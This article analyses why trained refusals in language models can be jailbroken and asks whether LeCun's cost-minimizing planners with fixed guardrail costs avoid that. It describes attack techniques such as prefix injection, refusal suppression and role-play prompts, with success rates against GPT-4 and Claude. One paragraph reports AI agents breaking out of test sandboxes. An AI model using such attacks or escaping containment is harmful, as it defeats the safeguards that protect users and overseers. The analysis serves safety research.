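# Jailbreaks of trained refusals, and whether planners that minimize a fixed cost avoid them

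## How a trained refusal and a cost-minimizing planner each choose what to do

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI system do what its safety measures exist to prevent. The term mostly applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text in reply to a user's prompt. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, such as a request for a bomb recipe. A trained refusal is this learned tendency to decline, which is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Users have been getting around trained refusals since the first chatbots went public, often just by rewording the request.

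Some researchers blame jailbreaks on the design of language models rather than the quality of their training. The best known is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and New York University professor who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2024, when he gave the talks discussed below. He proposes leaving decisions to a planner, an agent that predicts the outcomes of its possible actions, assigns each outcome a cost, and carries out the actions with the lowest cost. One part of the cost measures how far the agent is from what the user asked for. Another part, which users cannot change, penalizes dangerous outcomes. No general agent of this kind exists, so nobody can attack one to test whether it would still have jailbreaks, and the question remains open. The evidence comes from small planners in simulation, a few robot arms, and language models with added safety scores.

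### A refusal is a likely output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. LeCun described this loop in a 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole answer y of n tokens:

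```
p(y|x) = p(y1|x) · p(y2|x, y1) · … · p(yn|x, y1, …, yn−1)
```

The first and longest phase of training only teaches the network to predict text, and afterward the network does not reliably refuse any kind of request. It learns to do so during fine-tuning, a shorter phase of further training on chosen examples.

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt x and a good answer y. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss −log p(y|x), which raises the probability of the good answer. When the prompt asks for something harmful, the good answer is a refusal. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the refusal's probability lowers the total probability of all other answers. LeCun points out that language-model training in general lowers the probability of bad continuations only in this indirect way, by raising the probability of the right ones.

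In preference training, raters judge several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments as a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The developers then adjust the language model's weights to raise the average r(x, y) over the answers it samples. If the raters prefer polite refusals to harmful answers, the model becomes more likely to refuse. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, though LeCun credits the feedback rather than the reinforcement learning, and notes that some versions use no reinforcement learning.

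Neither procedure installs a rule. Afterwards, the chance that the model declines a prompt is the sum of p(y|x) over all the answers y that amount to declining, and the network computes those probabilities the same way it computes the probability of any other answer. If it declines a certain prompt with probability 0.99, about one answer in a hundred will comply over many tries. Changing the prompt can change every factor in the product, because each one is conditioned on x. Here x is the whole input, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, and any document or web page that the model has been reading.

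Fine-tuning can keep the probability of refusal high on prompts that resemble its training examples. LeCun loosely estimated that developers can cover "80% or whatever" of the questions people will ask, while the prompts in the training data remain a tiny share of all possible prompts.

He was speaking in early 2024. Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may address whether to comply. They generate it by the same token-by-token sampling, so a refusal at the end of it is still a draw from p(y|x). Companies also use separate filter programs that scan prompts and answers and can block a reply, but these are not trained refusals.

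### What a planner minimizes

The two designs are most similar in the reward model, a function that scores answers. LeCun calls it "very similar" to the objective that a planner would use. But developers typically use the reward model during training and then release the language model without it, while a planner searches against its objective every time it acts.

To search, the planner must predict the results of actions. An encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, the state z. A learned world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. For any sequence of H actions, the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model with the next action, producing the predicted states ẑ1, …, ẑH before the agent moves.

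The state omits most of the image by design, since it needs to hold only what matters for planning. A cost on predicted states therefore cannot penalize anything the encoder has dropped. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a small planner, LeWM, whose encoder compresses each image into 192 numbers. A linear readout of those numbers recovered the position of a robot's gripper almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99) but barely recovered its yaw, the direction it faces (0.12). A nonlinear readout raised the yaw correlation to only 0.21.

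With predicted states in hand, the planner's choice is a minimization. Write g for the goal and a for a candidate sequence of actions:

```
a* = argmin over a of
     [ w · C_task(ẑ1, …, ẑH; g)  +  λ · Σt C_guard(ẑt) ]
```

C_task is the task cost, the distance between the predicted states and the goal. In the simplest planners, it is the distance between the last predicted state alone and the encoding of a photograph of the goal. C_guard is the guardrail cost, which penalizes unsafe predicted states. The weights w and λ set how much each cost counts. The planner executes a*, the sequence that minimizes the bracketed expression.

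*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard, is the source of the guardrail term. The slides define guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and apply them to the entire predicted trajectory. The formula therefore adds up C_guard over every step, because a plan may end well and still pass through something terrible on the way. The slides call for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", but they do not specify a formula for combining the two costs. A weighted sum is the simplest choice, and it makes the guardrail a soft penalty that a large enough gain on the task can outweigh. A hard constraint would instead reject every plan whose guardrail cost exceeds a set limit. The slides also leave open where a guardrail cost should come from, and they list "learning cost modules" among the problems to solve.

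Suppose a kitchen robot must carry a boiling kettle from the stove to a table while a child plays on the floor nearby. Its task cost falls as the kettle's predicted position gets closer to the table, and its guardrail cost rises as that position gets closer to the child. The fastest route is straight across the floor, past the child's head. Going round the counter takes longer but keeps the guardrail cost low. The robot's choice depends on how the two costs are weighted, how steeply the guardrail cost rises, and whether the world model correctly predicts where the kettle and the child will be. If someone tells the robot to hurry or to forget about the child, those words can affect only the task cost in LeCun's design. His case for the safety of such agents starts from this restriction.

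The child is harder to plan around than a table because the robot's actions do not determine where the child will run. In LeCun's slides, the world model has extra variables that represent unknown factors, so the planner can predict several futures for the same actions and plan for the average one or the worst. These two approaches could easily lead to different routes through the kitchen, since a route that is safe on average may be dangerous if the child stands up.

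In the podcast interview, LeCun sketches a chatbot that works on the same principle, with answers as its actions instead of movements. The system would hold a draft answer as a list of numbers, adjust it until a cost function rated it a good answer to the prompt, and then pass it to a simple decoder that puts it into words. A guardrail cost could score the draft alongside the task cost, so the system's search for an answer would take both into account before it produced any text.

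### One planning cycle

LeCun's slides describe this way of acting as "identical to Model Predictive Control", which engineers have used in industrial processes since the 1970s. Such a controller uses a model to plan a short stretch ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, measures where it ended up, and plans again from there.

That leaves the question of how to find a cheap plan among the countless possible ones. Many small planners use the cross-entropy method, a kind of guided trial and error. For the kettle robot, one cycle would go like this:

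1. The encoder turns the camera image into a state. The planner draws a few hundred random sequences of movements from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve for each movement, centred at first on not moving.
2. For every sequence, the world model predicts the chain of states that would follow. In some of these futures the kettle travels towards the table, in some it swings over the child, and in most it wanders about to no purpose.
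3. The planner computes the cost of each future, task and guardrail together, and ranks the sequences.
4. It keeps the cheapest few, the elites, and refits the distribution to them. Their average becomes the new centre and their variance the new spread.
5. It draws a fresh batch from the refitted distribution and goes back to step 2. Round by round the samples crowd around cheap plans, which here should mean routes that reach the table and stay clear of the child.
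6. After a fixed number of rounds the planner takes the centre of the last distribution as its plan, executes the first part of it, looks through the camera again, and starts over.

Maes and colleagues draw 300 action sequences per round, keep 30, and run up to 30 rounds, so making a single plan can require predicting the outcomes of 9,000 sequences. Even then, the method isn't guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan, and it becomes harder to apply as the space of actions grows.

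LeCun prefers to search for plans by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a plan in the direction that lowers its cost. He expects this to be far more efficient than generating many candidates and ranking them. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on its own planner, and gradient descent did worse. Without replanning, gradient descent solved 22 percent of maze problems and 28 percent of problems in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The cross-entropy method, which generates and ranks candidates, solved 80 and 86 percent.

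Replanning also helps. Each predicted state builds on the one before, so errors accumulate, and the computed cost (the planner's own estimate of a plan's cost) drifts away from the true cost (the plan's cost when executed). Replanning from a new observation removes some of that error. It raised the success rate of Zhou and colleagues' planner from 80 to 98 percent in the maze, and from 74 to 96 percent on a task of finding the door between two rooms. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, reran the released LeWM planner and measured smaller gains, from 64 to 70 percent when a robot arm had to move a cube and from 77 to 85 percent on another two-room task.

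Designers choose how often a planner takes in a new image. LeWM does so only after carrying out its entire plan, which lasts 25 timesteps of the simulation. Other planners do so after every action. For a robot with a kettle, this interval is a safety matter in its own right, because the guardrail cost applies to the child's predicted positions, and those predictions don't account for the child getting up between images.

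### The planners that exist

Three published planners, all co-authored by LeCun, show the present scale. DINO-WM, by Zhou and colleagues, works in six simulated environments: two for navigation, one for moving an arm to a given pose, and three for manipulating a T-shaped block, a rope, and a heap of small particles. It reached its goal in 90 to 98 percent of trials on the four tasks scored by success rate. Success fell to 34 percent when the blocks had shapes that were absent from its training data. Computing one plan took 53 seconds on a single graphics processor, with far fewer samples than LeWM uses.

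Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the world model of V-JEPA 2-AC on about 62 hours of robot-arm video, then used it to control real arms in two laboratories that the training data did not include. It moved the gripper to a target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65 percent of trials and a box in 25 percent. It picked up and put down the cup in 80 percent of trials and the box in 65 percent. These rates rest on ten trials per task in each laboratory. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also had to supply two intermediate goal images, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. Each action took 16 seconds to compute, so a pick-and-place run of 18 actions involves nearly five minutes of planning, which is too slow for a kitchen with a child in it.

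LeWM is the smallest and fastest. It has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, and completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Its goals in the cube and reaching tasks lie only 25 timesteps from the start, and Maes and colleagues list short horizons among its limitations. LeCun's slides describe a much longer plan, a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. A hierarchy of planners would break the trip down into getting to the airport, finding a taxi and going down to the street, with guardrails at every level.

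None of the three systems has a guardrail cost. Each minimizes only the distance to its goal. Their success rates are evidence that this kind of search can steer a robot through a short task, but they don't show whether a safety term would hold. The systems also take their goals as images, and Assran and colleagues leave language goals to future work, so the kettle robot would need a goal translator to turn what a person says into a task cost. The closest thing to a safety limit is in V-JEPA 2-AC, where the researchers capped each arm movement at about 13 centimetres because large movements were rare in the training data.

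## The argument that a planner with a fixed safety cost cannot be jailbroken

LeCun has not published this argument as a proof. Its steps are scattered over lectures and interviews that he has given since 2024. Put together in their strongest form, they run like this:

1. A trained refusal holds only on prompts close to the ones in the model's training data.
2. Those prompts are a tiny part of all the prompts that a user could write.
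3. A planner's action comes from minimizing a cost, and not from a learned response to the prompt.
4. The guardrail cost does not depend on the prompt.
5. So no prompt can make the planner take an unsafe action.

### Why trained refusals have gaps

LeCun thinks fine-tuning can cover 80 percent of the questions people actually send, which are mostly similar to one another. The set of possible prompts is vastly larger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of only 20 tokens, while the language models in his slides learned from about 10^13 tokens of text. For ordinary users, the 80 percent matters more than the size of this set, but an attacker chooses the prompt deliberately and benefits just as much from one that nobody else would write.

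A network that has learned to decline ten thousand harmful requests may well decline one that was not in its training data, so low coverage does not by itself mean that refusals fail. LeCun allows for this by counting prompts that are "similar" to the training data as covered, but he claims that good behaviour fails beyond some distance from that data. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview he gives two examples. People have added a seemingly random string of characters to a prompt and got a completely different answer, which he calls a way to jailbreak the system. Others have replaced a few words of an English question with the same words in another language and got nonsense. Two years later, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he still says that there is "always a long tail" of prompts outside the training set, and that paying experts to write answers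 for them gets ridiculously expensive.

A jailbreak requires the model to understand the request and answer it well while only its refusal fails. A strange prompt that just makes the model produce nonsense is harmless. LeCun's picture of a fine-tuned model as "a giant lookup table" suggests that its abilities and refusals would fail together. The first step of his argument therefore needs the added premise that a model's abilities extend to prompts its refusals do not cover, which researchers call mismatched generalization.

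A theorem from 2023 supports the same step without any counting of prompts. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

```
P = α · P_bad + (1 − α) · P_good
```

Fine-tuning makes α small. A prompt x can make it large again, because conditioning on x changes the weight of each part according to Bayes' rule:

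```
α(x) = α · P_bad(x) / [ α · P_bad(x) + (1 − α) · P_good(x) ]
```

If P_bad is more likely than P_good to produce a prompt, reading that prompt shifts the model's weight towards P_bad. An attacker can therefore keep adding sentences in the style of P_bad until the model continues in that style.

The theorem needs three assumptions. The weight α must be above zero. The bad part must go on behaving badly after the prompt. And the two parts must stay distinguishable: each further sentence typical of P_bad must favour P_bad over P_good by at least some average amount β, measured in log-probability, however long the text already is. Then n sentences multiply the odds of the bad part by roughly e^(βn), and the weight of the good part falls below a chosen ε once

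```
n ≈ [ log(1/α) + log(1/ε) ] / β
```

If β is 1 and fine-tuning has reduced α to one in a million, the attacker needs about 19 sentences to bring the good part's weight below one percent. Reducing α by another factor of a million means the attacker needs only 14 more.

The theorem concerns an idealized model. It shows that such a prompt exists but not how to find one, and a real network may not split into two parts that obey these rules. A model that became more likely to refuse as a prompt grew stranger could break the assumption that the bad part keeps behaving badly. The theorem also does not apply to behaviour with a probability of exactly zero. Fine-tuning cannot easily reduce a probability to zero, because the usual output layer of a language model gives every token some positive probability. A program that checks each output and rejects the forbidden ones can do so, at least for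 outputs it recognizes as forbidden. LeCun's planner needs a check of this kind.

### The argument from accumulating errors

LeCun's Harvard slides also contain a more famous argument against language models, under the line "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

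```
P(correct) = (1 − e)^n
```

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37 percent chance of being correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that an answer never recovers from one. In the podcast interview, LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". The second assumption fails when a model corrects an error a few lines later.

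On the slide, LeCun concludes from this formula that language models cannot be made "factual, non-toxic, etc." and are not controllable. The formula describes drift, meaning that a longer answer is more likely to contain a mistake, even when the question is innocent. It does not explain jailbreaks, because it has no term for the prompt or an attacker. A jailbreak changes the prompt so that the harmful answer becomes the likely one, and the model can then write that whole answer without drifting. Lowering e might even make jailbreaks more harmful, since a bomb recipe with fewer mistakes is more dangerous.

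The formula is also a poor reason to prefer planners. Prediction errors accumulate over the steps of a plan too, and replanning cannot undo a harmful movement the robot has already made.

### What the planner is meant to change

At the AI for Good summit in July 2025, LeCun objected that a language model's prompt has to serve as its objective (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). He called the prompt "a very weak specification" because what the model does with it depends entirely on its training. In his own architecture, he said, "the system can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", and he called such a system "safe by construction".

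The words "subject to" may clarify how the two costs combine, which the 2024 slides left open. Engineers use the phrase for a hard constraint, and the argument is much stronger if LeCun means one.

In Paris in February 2025, he had repeated his slides' call for safety by design and not by fine-tuning, which he said is "the case for LLMs", according to the transcription in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

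LeCun's statements from 2026 are harsher about language models but add little about how a guardrail would work. By then he had left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which develops world models, so he now has a commercial interest in the comparison. The show notes of Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), a podcast episode from May, list his belief that language models are "intrinsically unsafe". Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a summary of the same conversation, gives his reason: these models cannot accurately predict the consequences of what they do. This differs from his argument about uncovered prompts, but it also supports the case for planners, because a guardrail cost scores predicted consequences and so cannot work in a system that predicts none.

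In October 2026 LeCun commented on a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him saying the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and called the incidents "totally preventable".

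If LeCun is right about those agents, they did harm without being jailbroken, by pursuing an assigned goal through means that nobody had effectively ruled out. He describes a planner as also doing exactly what its objective specifies, so one whose guardrail cost did not penalize breaking into other people's computers could have done the same. The tighter sandbox he proposes is outside the agent and would help as much with a language model as with a planner.

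The remaining step is that the guardrail cost does not depend on the prompt. This is plausible for a robot, because boiling water burns a child no matter who gave the order or how they phrased it. In the formula for the planner's choice, the goal g appears only in the task cost.

It is harder to maintain for a chatbot. The answer "Yes, in equal parts" is harmless after a question about oil and vinegar, but possibly deadly after a question about two cleaning products. To distinguish these cases, a guardrail cost would have to depend on the conversation as well as the answer, including the text that the user wrote. In the podcast interview, LeCun suggested "obey humans" as a guardrail, along with a second one against obeying when that would hurt other humans. The first guardrail also depends on what the user wrote, because a planner cannot evaluate obedience without knowing the order.

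A narrower version of the premise holds. No prompt changes the guardrail function, the rule that turns inputs into a number, but a prompt may change some of those inputs.

### Three meanings of "immune"

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what a planner is supposed to be immune to. Let a*(x) be the plan that the planner chooses after prompt x, and let τ be the highest guardrail cost that its designers accept. At least three different claims could then be meant:

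```
fixed function:       C_guard is the same function for every x
acceptable forecast:  the computed guardrail cost of a*(x) is at most τ, for every x
acceptable outcome:   the true guardrail cost of a*(x) is at most τ, for every x
```

Here, the true guardrail cost represents the harm the plan does when the agent executes it. Only an acceptable outcome rules out that harm.

It follows almost directly from LeCun's premises that the safety function is fixed. The designers write C_guard so that users have no access to it, and it affects every action because the planner acts by minimizing costs. This alone is more than a trained refusal offers, since a language model has no separate part that holds the safety rule where users can't access it.

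But the task cost can outweigh the guardrail cost even if the guardrail function doesn't change. Suppose the kettle robot compares two routes. The straight one has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 3, and the detour has a task cost of 4 and a guardrail cost of 0.5. With equal weights the totals are 5 and 4.5, so the robot takes the detour. Then the user insists that the task is urgent, and the goal translator doubles the weight of the task cost but leaves the guardrail as it was. The totals become 7 and 8.5, so the robot takes the straight route and carries boiling water past the child's head.

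A hard constraint prevents this particular trade:

```
a* = argmin over a of  C_task(ẑ1, …, ẑH; g)
     subject to        C_guard(ẑt) ≤ τ  at every step t
```

Setting τ to 1 rules out the straight route, however urgent the task is. But the search can still return a plan that violates the constraint. The cross-entropy method uses the centre of its last distribution as the plan. If half of the best samples pass the child on the left and half on the right, their average can go straight through the child, even though every sample was acceptable. Gradient descent can also stop at a plan that violates the constraint. Sometimes no acceptable plan exists, or the search fails to find one in time.

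The simplest fix is to check the final plan before executing it and switch to a fallback if the plan fails the check. The fallback has to pass the same check, because even stopping can be dangerous, for example when a robot is holding a boiling kettle over a child. If there is always a fallback that passes, then every plan the robot executes has an acceptable forecast, whatever the prompt. This is the strongest part of LeCun's case, because trained refusals offer no comparable guarantee.

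His premises leave one step unsupported, the step from an acceptable forecast to an acceptable outcome. He acknowledged this gap in the podcast interview, where he said there are "two ways you can be wrong" while explaining when a planner would still need to learn by trial and error. The objective may not reflect what you want, or the world model may mispredict what will happen. His examples were a cyclist who misjudges whether the bike is about to fall and a fighter whose opponent makes an unexpected move. Either error can give a harmful plan a low computed guardrail cost, so that the plan passes the check.

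A safety margin would close the gap if the errors had a known limit. If the true guardrail cost of a plan never exceeded the computed cost by more than δ, the designers could lower the planner's limit from τ to τ − δ, and every plan that passed would have an acceptable outcome. But δ has to cover every plan that the search might choose, for every goal that a user might set, and testing usually shows only the average error over the situations that the testers tried.

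A prompt can therefore still lead to an unsafe plan. A user who cannot change the guardrail can still ask for the kettle to go to a corner of the kitchen that rarely appears in the world model's training data, where its predictions about the child are poor. The search can make the problem worse because it favors plans with a low predicted cost, and that cost is too low when the model underestimates a plan's danger.

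In the Digital Watch transcript, LeCun says that designing or training guardrails that prevent dangerous behaviour is "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. In 2024 he told Fridman that there would be no mathematical proof that a system is safe. Instead, he said, engineers would add guardrails and correct them when the system did something unexpected. He compares this process to the decades of refinement that made jet engines reliable. He expects the chance of serious harm from an AI system to end up about as small as the chance that an airliner blows up on a given flight.

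Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, who moderated the 2025 session, objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries in the world, while AI is barely regulated. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving assistance already has to pass careful tests, and that chatbots don't have to because their risk of major harm is small. For jailbreaks, a more important weakness of the comparison is that a planner has to withstand people who deliberately search for its flaws, whereas an engine has to withstand weather and metal fatigue. Someone who tries a thousand requests on a planner may easily produce a failure that would almost never occur by accident.

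Correcting guardrails after each surprise also sounds like the way developers patch language models after each new jailbreak. LeCun's design would still have an advantage if the guardrail cost is a single function that every plan must pass. An engineer who changed that function to penalize scalding would fix it for all prompts at once, including those in untested languages and styles. A new refusal example in a language model's training data may help only with prompts that resemble it. In practice, the size of the advantage depends on where the guardrail cost comes from. If engineers train it on examples of harmful states, it too can fail on states unlike those examples.

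## Competing objectives in language models and in planners

The same weights in a language model are trained to continue ordinary text, follow instructions and refuse some requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named this failure competing objectives and gave it as one of two explanations for jailbreaks. The other, mismatched generalization, concerns inputs that safety training did not cover.

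### How a prompt makes refusing costly

In an attack called prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a harmless phrase of agreement. Wei and colleagues think that two training objectives then make a refusal less likely. Training penalizes models for ignoring harmless instructions, so the model opens with the phrase. Pretraining has made a refusal improbable after such a phrase, because people who have just agreed cheerfully seldom go on to decline, so the model continues into the harmful answer.

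Refusal suppression tells the model not to use the apologies and stock words that refusals usually contain. Following this instruction lowers the probability of every token that typically starts a refusal, so the answer starts some other way and again tends to continue as it began. Neither attack hides the harmful request. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper that restates both of the 2023 explanations, puts claims of an educational or research purpose in the same class because they strengthen the model's tendency to help.

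Wei and colleagues trace the problem to what developers optimize. Their example is the objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training they take as the basis for GPT-4's:

```
maximize   average r(x, y)  −  β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)  +  γ · average log p(ordinary text)
```

The first term is the reward model's score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model p has moved from p_ref, the model before preference training. The last term rewards p for still predicting ordinary text well. Safety affects only the first term, so even a perfect optimizer would give up some safety to improve the other two.

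### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using only what a customer could type. They started with 32 harmful requests from the companies' own red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Sixteen were the examples in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and sixteen came from an Anthropic dataset. These should have been hard targets, because the companies had used such examples to guide safety training. A second set held 317 requests written by GPT-4 that both GPT-4 and Claude declined when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data.

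The researchers compared 30 methods. One was a control that sent the request unchanged. The others included single techniques, combinations of them, attacks partly written by a language model, and four popular prompts from a website for sharing jailbreaks. The researchers labelled the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if the answer was on topic. They did not grade accuracy, so some of the answers counted as successes may have been useless to a criminal.

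These are some of the success rates on the 32 requests:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with its rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| AIM, a role-play prompt from the website | 75% | 0% |
| Largest combination of techniques | 94% | 81% |
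| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The best evidence for competing objectives comes from the rows where the researchers changed only the wording of the instruction. Prefix injection mostly stopped working with a neutral greeting, which does not commit the model to helping. Refusal suppression stopped working altogether when the researchers reversed its rules to encourage apologies. The samples are small, though. Of 32 requests, 22 percent is seven and 6 percent is two. The combination attack's 94 percent is weaker evidence for competing objectives, because that attack also encodes the request, which exploits mismatched generalization.

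On the 317 requests, the largest combination of attacks succeeded 93 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 87 percent against Claude. At least one of the three best attacks worked on 96 percent of the requests for GPT-4 and 99 percent for Claude.

Anthropic appears to have trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. However, Claude also refused a harmless request with the same role-play framing, and other kinds of attack still succeeded.

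OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models' weights private, so Wei and colleagues could only infer the mechanism from behaviour. Researchers with access to model internals have since found more direct signs of it. According to the literature review in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), some jailbreaks weaken refusal without reversing the model's internal judgment that a request is harmful. In role play, models have also complied after reasoning that acknowledged the risk, which they would not do if they had failed to recognize the harm.

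Wei and colleagues argued that scaling alone would not solve the problem, because the conflict comes from the training objective and not from the size of the model or dataset. The same attack principles worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4 once they had adjusted the prompts. One attack, AIM, succeeded 97 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 75 percent on the more capable GPT-4, but that drop does not contradict their claim. They suggested that a full solution might have to build human values into pretraining.

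### How preference training keeps harmful answers possible

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, blame one term of the objective in particular, the KL penalty. Developers include it to keep the tuned model useful, since a model trained only to please a reward model might end up declining everything. Without the pretraining term, the best possible model under this objective has a known form:

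```
p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential is never zero, so any answer that was possible before preference training remains possible afterwards, however badly it scores. Suppose p_ref gives a refusal and a harmful answer the same probability, and the refusal scores 5 points higher. The refusal becomes about 148 times as likely as the harmful answer when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.5. Lowering β further makes the harmful answer rarer without removing it, and also weakens the penalty for moving away from p_ref, which keeps the model useful.

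Su and colleagues prove a theorem about how an attacker can exploit this leftover probability. They call a model jailbroken on a harmful topic when its harmful answers together have a probability above a small threshold. They assume that rewording a prompt can shift the model's distribution over answers by a limited amount. The guaranteed minimum chance that a jailbreak exists then rises with the size of that shift and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. Su and colleagues assume the attacker's power rather than measure it, so the theorem doesn't show how strong real attackers are.

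Their remedy is to change what the KL penalty compares. For every harmful prompt x in the training data, they make a safer version x_s, in the simplest case by adding a sentence about ethical standards at the front. The model in training still sees x, but the penalty now measures its distance from the answers that the old model would give to x_s:

```
maximize   average r(x, y)  −  β · KL( p(·|x) ‖ p_ref(·|x_s) )
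```

p_ref(y|x_s) then replaces p_ref(y|x) in the formula for the best model. Su and colleagues conclude that the best model never gives harmful answers that have zero probability after x_s. A language model's output layer rarely assigns zero probability to any answer, so in practice the change makes harmful answers less likely from the start but still possible.

They tested the idea on an open model, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from raters' choices without a separate reward model. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, they averaged success rates over ten kinds of attack and the plain request. The average was 44.5 percent before DPO, 42.0 percent after ordinary DPO, and 37.0 percent after their version. On 100 requests from another collection, AdvBench, the averages were 40.1, 28.4 and 20.9 percent. Their version made the model slightly less helpful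 than ordinary DPO did, with a score of 6.6 against 6.8 on the MT-Bench test.

The gain depended on which sentence they added. These figures are for the best of four sentences, and the worst did about as badly as ordinary DPO. When they also put the best sentence in front of harmless training prompts, the model became easier to attack than one trained with ordinary DPO. Since more than a third of the HarmBench attacks still worked after the fix, the KL penalty is probably a small part of the explanation.

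*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) argues that the same penalty stops training from reaching high-scoring answers that the original model rarely gives. If these include safe ways of answering a dangerous question, weakening the penalty could help with safety too.

### What later training changed

Since 2024, developers have trained models to rank instructions by source, so that a developer's standing instructions outrank a user's. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) credits the original work with making models more robust to conflicts between the two by fine-tuning them on artificial examples. This is a fairly direct answer to refusal suppression, because a developer's instruction to refuse should override a user's instruction not to. But the ranking is itself learned, and a prompt may still get around it.

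OpenAI changed the reward as well. For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, stopped rewarding the model for deciding correctly whether to refuse. They scored its answer for helpfulness h and safety s, each between 0 and 1, and multiplied the two:

```
reward = h · s
```

If the helpfulness score h and the safety score s were added, a fully helpful but dangerous answer would score 1, the same as a perfectly safe but useless one, whereas multiplying them gives the dangerous answer 0. The product still allows some safety to be traded for helpfulness, because an answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5 scores higher than a fully safe answer with h = 0.4. The scheme also makes the two goals conflict less often, since a refusal that offers useful alternatives can count as helpful. In a controlled comparison, it made answers safer on requests that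 could serve good or bad purposes and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. As with other reward models, though, the released model does not compute h · s before it answers.

Other methods train directly on attacks. In *GPT-Red* (2026), also from OpenAI, one model earns reward for steering a conversation towards the most harmful answer possible, while a second learns to refuse or to answer safely. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared several ways of making models more resistant. The strongest ones also made models substantially less willing to follow harmless instructions on two tests. Part of that loss came from the researchers' choice of settings, but milder settings still traded safety against helpfulness, losing less helpfulness for a smaller gain in safety.

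How well current models resist jailbreaks depends heavily on who made them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 1,500 attacks for the research organisation FAR.AI, many using role play, false authority or refusal suppression. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as explosives or hacking. Of the 500 attacks that an experienced attacker wrote by hand, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

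That result is strong evidence against the claim that every language model must fall to simple attacks of this kind. It does not show that the goals have stopped competing inside the two stronger models. Timm and colleagues tested the companies' online services, which usually add separate filters to the model's own training. They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which tend to work best against well-defended models.

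### The kettle robot's version of the trade

The kettle robot makes the same kind of trade when its guardrail is a soft penalty that urgency can outweigh. To find the point at which its choice flips, suppose the short route has a task cost of 4 and a guardrail cost of 2, while the detour has a task cost of 9 and a guardrail cost of 0. Their totals are:

```
short route:   4w + 2λ
detour:        9w
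```

| Task weight w | Guardrail weight λ | Short route | Detour | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 | short route |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 9 | detour |
| 2 | 3 | 14 | 18 | short route |

In the last row, a user's urgency has doubled w. The short route wins whenever 4w + 2λ is less than 9w, which simplifies to

```
5w > 2λ
```

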